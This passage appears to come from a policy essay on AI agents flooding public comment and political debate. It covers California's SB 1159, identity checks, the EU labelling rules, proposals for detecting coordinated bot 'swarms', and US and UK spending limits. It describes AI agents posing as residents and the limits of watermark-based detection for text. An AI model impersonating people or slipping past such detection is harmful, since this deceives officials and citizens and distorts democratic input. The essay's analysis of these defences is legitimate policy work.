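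An agency could count only the people who confirm their comments. At South Coast, two of the 172 people contacted confirmed that they had sent an email. At that rate, the 20,000 emails would have counted as about 230 people, though the board could still have read every argument. Such a rule would miss many genuine senders, since most people ignore official emails. It would be reasonably fair only if supporters and opponents were equally likely to reply.

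Email confirmation would not be enough, because whoever submits the comment can supply an address they control. A code posted to a resident's home would be harder to fake, though a small council might struggle to pay for it. The Bay Area Air District has indicated it may replace emailed comments with a website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

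### California's SB 1159

SB 1159, the bill that followed the air board emails, is now law. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against it in either chamber or any committee, and the legislature sent it to the governor on 28 August 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a note by the law firm Sheppard, *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

The law amends the state's rules on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review so that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" exclude AI systems. Agencies therefore don't have to answer an AI's records requests or give it speaking time at a school board meeting. The law also makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, including as an aid for a disability, as long as the volume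 and frequency are roughly what one person would ordinarily manage.

Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, described a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, according to CalMatters. The law would let such a city ignore comments from autonomous agents, but the city would first have to identify them. Agencies may use the detection tools that California requires AI companies to provide. Those tools rely mainly on hidden marks, which the state requires in images, video and audio, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). A written comment would probably have no such mark. The tools might catch a fake speaker on a video call, but they wouldn't have helped South Coast's staff with 20,000 emails.

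The ban on false representation also applies only if someone used AI, so a fraud in California like the one the lead generators committed in 2017 would be illegal only if it broke some other law. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that AI did not write the South Coast letters, the new ban might not have applied to them. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies. The word "knowingly" could also protect a client who pays a contractor and asks no questions, as the broadband companies did.

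The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reports the objections of two civil liberties groups. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding whether a comment came from a person, and might have to intrude on people's privacy to find out. California's Brown Act, which governs local meetings, lets people comment under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could avoid an awkward records request by declaring that an AI had sent it. A journalist who uses AI to send the same request to every county might also exceed what the law considers ordinary for one person. The final text reduces the danger for a single letter like the nurse's, but much less for the journalist's requests.

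### Labels on AI messages

SB 1159 covers only dealings with government. An older California law bans bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It probably doesn't apply if the owner's agents pose as residents on social media while the council is considering a ban, unless an election or ballot measure is under way. California passed further disclosure laws in 2026, but National Law Review describes two of them as rules for product advertisements and for customer service chatbots at large companies, so Californians will have a clearer right to know that an airline's chatbot is artificial when they contact customer service than when they argue with it about night flights.

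The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Publishers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An airline whose press office approved articles written by its AI agents might therefore not need to label them.

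A label can show that software wrote a message without showing that one person paid for a thousand of them. Rules that force people to identify themselves can conflict with the right to speak anonymously, which matters to people who fear reprisals. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The signature suggested a group, but readers could not have known how many parents were concerned. A credential could preserve anonymity and remove this confusion, though nobody knows whether US courts would let a government require one for leaflets.

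### Detection, shields and an observatory

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, with public audits of the results. The detectors would look for coordination without judging whether posts are true. The proposal doesn't rely on labels, because the operators of malicious swarms will ignore them. Platforms may resist, since fake accounts increase the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities exclude noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

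An optional "AI shield" would show users how likely a post is to come from a swarm and let them hide it. This could help the nurse's assistant when thirty fake neighbours join her group, because the platform can see connections between accounts that she can't. But a swarm could report honest users as bots until the shield hid them.

Schroeder and colleagues would make swarms less profitable by stopping platforms from paying for views that swarms generate and requiring platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic. They also discuss using clearly marked AI agents to answer false claims, but call this perhaps the most dangerous remedy, since a government could use such agents against its critics. They think friendly swarms couldn't simply match hostile ones, because honest campaigners can't use deception and outrage spreads further than civil argument.

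An "AI Influence Observatory" would connect academic groups, charities and international bodies that investigate such campaigns. It would set common standards of evidence and publish verified reports that regulators could use when imposing penalties. With access to platform data, it could have helped settle how far Meta's account of the 2026 campaigns conflicts with that of the US officials who spoke to The New York Times. It would be of little use in a residents' group, where thirty accounts are too few to interest an international body and the vote would be over before a report came out. Nobody has yet tested whether these remedies would work together.

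### Spending limits in the United States

Even perfect detection would not stop an owner from running a million agents under his own name. In 1974 Congress tried to limit a comparable use of money in federal elections by capping what candidates could spend and barring anyone else from spending more than $1,000 a year independently to support or oppose a particular candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the spending limits but kept limits on donations to candidates, because a large donation could corrupt a politician or appear to.

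The Court reasoned that almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. It compared the limits to letting people drive as far as they like on one tank of petrol. It also rejected the government's argument that limits would make citizens' influence more equal, saying that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Equal influence is the main ground on which Rawls and Cohen would defend a limit.

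Later decisions extended the rule to companies and to ballot measures. A US city therefore couldn't cap what the owner spends on a referendum about night flights. A cap on the computing power he uses for it would probably fail too, because it would also limit his speech. *Buckley* upheld rules that make campaigns disclose their donors and spending, so the city could still require him to report what he spent.

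### Spending limits in the United Kingdom

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883 and national party spending since 2000. The government raised the limits in 2023 to reflect inflation. A party that contests every seat in Great Britain may now spend about £34 million in the year before a general election, while an outside group is limited to well under £1 million.

The limits don't equalise wealth, because in 2025 a party could still accept a donation of any size from a permitted donor. The government's plans that year for an elections bill focused on checking where donations came from. A rich donor can pay for a party's whole campaign but can't make it larger than its rivals' limits allow. The limits apply only for a set period before a vote, but this matters less because most of the effect of an AI conversation faded within months in the experiments, so an owner who spent early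 would have to pay again.

UK law also bans political advertising on television and radio, regardless of how much the advertiser spends. Animal Defenders International, an animal welfare group, challenged the ban because it wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The ban was meant to stop rich groups from using their money to dominate the debate, but it also blocked broadcasts by the kind of group that often begins with a minority view and a few generous donors. A spending limit is milder because it still lets such a group reach some of the people who disagree with it.

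### Whether compute counts as spending

Spending limits rely on larger campaigns costing more. In Britain, work that volunteers do unpaid in their own time doesn't count towards the limit, which favours campaigns with many supporters. An obedient AI agent is also unpaid, but its work comes from its owner's resources and not from another supporter. If a regulator treated agents as volunteers, the limit would do little to restrict campaigns that used them. If it counted what the owner paid for them, agents could still do a great deal of work while adding very little to the campaign's recorded spending.

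In the 2016 referendum on EU membership, a registered campaigner other than the two official ones could spend up to £700,000. At £33 for a 14-minute conversation with a professional canvasser, that would pay for about 21,000 conversations. At about £2, the rough cost of an AI text conversation in the 2026 US elections, it would pay for 350,000. Both sides could make the same gain, so a limit would still keep the largest spenders roughly level with each other. But each campaigner at the limit could pay for about sixteen times as many conversations, while a neighbour who knocks on doors could manage no more than before.

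Most of that £2 buys voters' attention and very little pays for computing, so a spending limit still has some effect. It has much less effect where attention is free, as in a residents' group or an official's inbox. An owner who ran open models on computers he already had could fill both with messages and have almost no spending to declare.

US disclosure rules have a similar gap. Federal rules that the election regulator wrote in 2006, largely with bloggers in mind, generally don't count an individual's unpaid political activity online, or the use of computer equipment for it, as a contribution or expenditure. A rich volunteer with a data centre might claim the same exemption as someone with a laptop. A regulator could value agents at the normal commercial price of the computing they use, and exempt enough to cover an ordinary person's assistant. Checking this would mean inspecting private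 computers or relying on what campaigners report.

### What each rule leaves open

Suppose again that a million residents have one agent each and the owner has a million agents. The table shows his share of influence under the contest formula in two cases. In the first case, he campaigns openly and influence grows in proportion to resources (r = 1). In the second, returns diminish (r = 0.5) and he poses as a million people whenever the rules allow it.

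| Rules | Owner campaigns openly, r = 1 | Owner poses as a million people if he can, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Each person can appear only once | 50% | 0.1% |
| Each apparent person may use at most 100 agents | 0.01% | 50% |
| Both rules | 0.01% | 0.001% |

A spending limit alone would not stop someone from inventing a million people with one agent each, because each would be under the limit. Identity checks could catch the invented people, but they don't restrict open spending. The two rules work well together in the table partly because it doesn't account for people breaking them. The table also leaves out the rules' drawbacks, which would affect a rich abolitionist as well as the airline owner.

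A campaign can also get round a spending limit with real people. In 2018 the UK's Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, had worked to a common plan with BeLeave, a youth group that spent more than £675,000 on digital advertising. Their combined spending was almost £500,000 over Vote Leave's £7 million limit, and the Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000. BeLeave's members were real people, so personhood credentials would not have exposed the breach. The Commission had to show that the two groups weren't independent, which it did two years after the vote.

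Paid outreach to real supporters could pass both checks, since everyone who willingly sends a comment has a valid credential. Election spending limits wouldn't apply, because a regulator's consultation isn't an election. The remaining option is to require whoever pays for a bulk mailing to an agency to put their name on it. This would not reduce the number of letters, but the South Coast board would have known before it voted who had hired Matt Klink.
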